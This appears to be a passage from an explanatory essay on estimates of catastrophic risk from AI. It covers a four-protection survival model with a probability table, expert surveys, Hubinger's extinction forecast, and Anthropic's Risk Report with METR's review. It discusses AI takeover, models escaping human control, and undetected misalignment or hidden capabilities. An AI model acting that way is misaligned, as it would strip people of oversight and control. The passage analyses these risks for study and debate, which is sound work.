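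Humanity needs only one of these to work. The three philosophers compare them to four biased coins, tossed one after another until one lands heads. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails, so the risk is the product of the four chances of failure. They tried several sets of figures, each giving the chance that a protection works if the earlier ones have failed:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
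|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| A ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Safe goals | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Detecting and disabling AI | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5 per cent or so. Someone who saw an 80 per cent chance that at least one of the first two protections would work would need to be at least 75 per cent confident in the other two to put the risk no higher than 5 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues think that each protection faces problems serious enough to make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable.

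This conclusion isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. It covers a few thousand years instead of about 50, and it may include people using AI to destroy humanity. It also doesn't count a future in which AI rules humanity but leaves people considerable freedom in their private lives, though that would clearly be a loss of control. The longer period matters a great deal because, as Cappelen and colleagues point out in *Responses to Critics*, even nation states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years.

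Starting with survival can reverse the bias from multiplication, but doesn't remove it. Suppose someone never gives any uncertain claim more than a 50 per cent chance. Their risk estimate can't exceed 1.6 per cent using Carlsmith's six premises, or fall below 6.25 per cent using the four ways to survive. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for what would prevent it. When there is little evidence, a starting assumption like this can determine much of the answer. The method is most useful for making optimists say which protection they are relying on.

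Racing could also weaken several protections at once. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a ban is difficult because no developer can stop the race alone, and that if people did achieve reliable oversight, they would probably use it as an opportunity to build more dangerous AI. For example, if racing cut the moderate optimist's confidence in each of the last three protections from 50 to 35 per cent, the risk would rise from 6.25 to 13.7 per cent.

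They consider accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban. If that is right, preventing a small accident has the hidden downside of making a ban less likely, although they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. The attack on Hugging Face has not led to a ban so far.

### What do experts think?

The best-known survey, now mainly of historical interest, is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They used three versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the version, 41.2 to 51.4 per cent of respondents put the chance above 10 per cent. For the version about future AI advances in general, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5 per cent, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 per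 cent.

Rendall and colleagues note that the researchers surveyed gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and that many experts now expect this within a decade. The survey therefore doesn't show what AI researchers think today.

The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees of an event on the subject at Harvard University, asked a slightly reworded version of the question before it began, gave a mean of 50.5 per cent. They had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

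A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their answers. The experts rated 24 risks for the following five years. One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and use AI and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

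If governments and organisations took no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). Only dangerous AI capabilities had an equally high average severity, and their chance of causing a catastrophe was 21.5 per cent. With practical safety measures, the experts lowered the estimate for competitive dynamics to between 5 and 10 per cent, while the estimate for dangerous capabilities stayed above 10 per cent.

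These figures are probabilities of a catastrophe, not of an AI takeover. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The 24 risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be added together. The confidence interval shows how uncertain the panel's average is, not how far that average might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They also cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent.

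Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in September 2026 that he thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Financial Express notes that this is his personal view and not Anthropic's. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His forecast is far more alarming than Carlsmith's, because it concerns extinction and covers only ten years. Hubinger knows the technical problem well, but people who expect AI to be dangerous are also more likely to choose a job like his.

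*Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, argues that there is no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. It blames recent hacking on training that rewards narrow measures of success. But a close race may keep companies from making these improvements, and whether they will make them is part of the dispute.

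### Is the risk from current models low?

Hubinger also said that the risk from today's models was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the company's own models, based on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the models being either aligned or too weak to do catastrophic harm.

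Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

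The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

Hubinger's forecast is compatible with METR's view, because he was writing about the next ten years and METR about models that existed in July. In Carlsmith's terms, those models were safe mainly because they weren't advanced enough, which leaves open how hard it is to align more advanced AI. That protection is also temporary, especially now that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.
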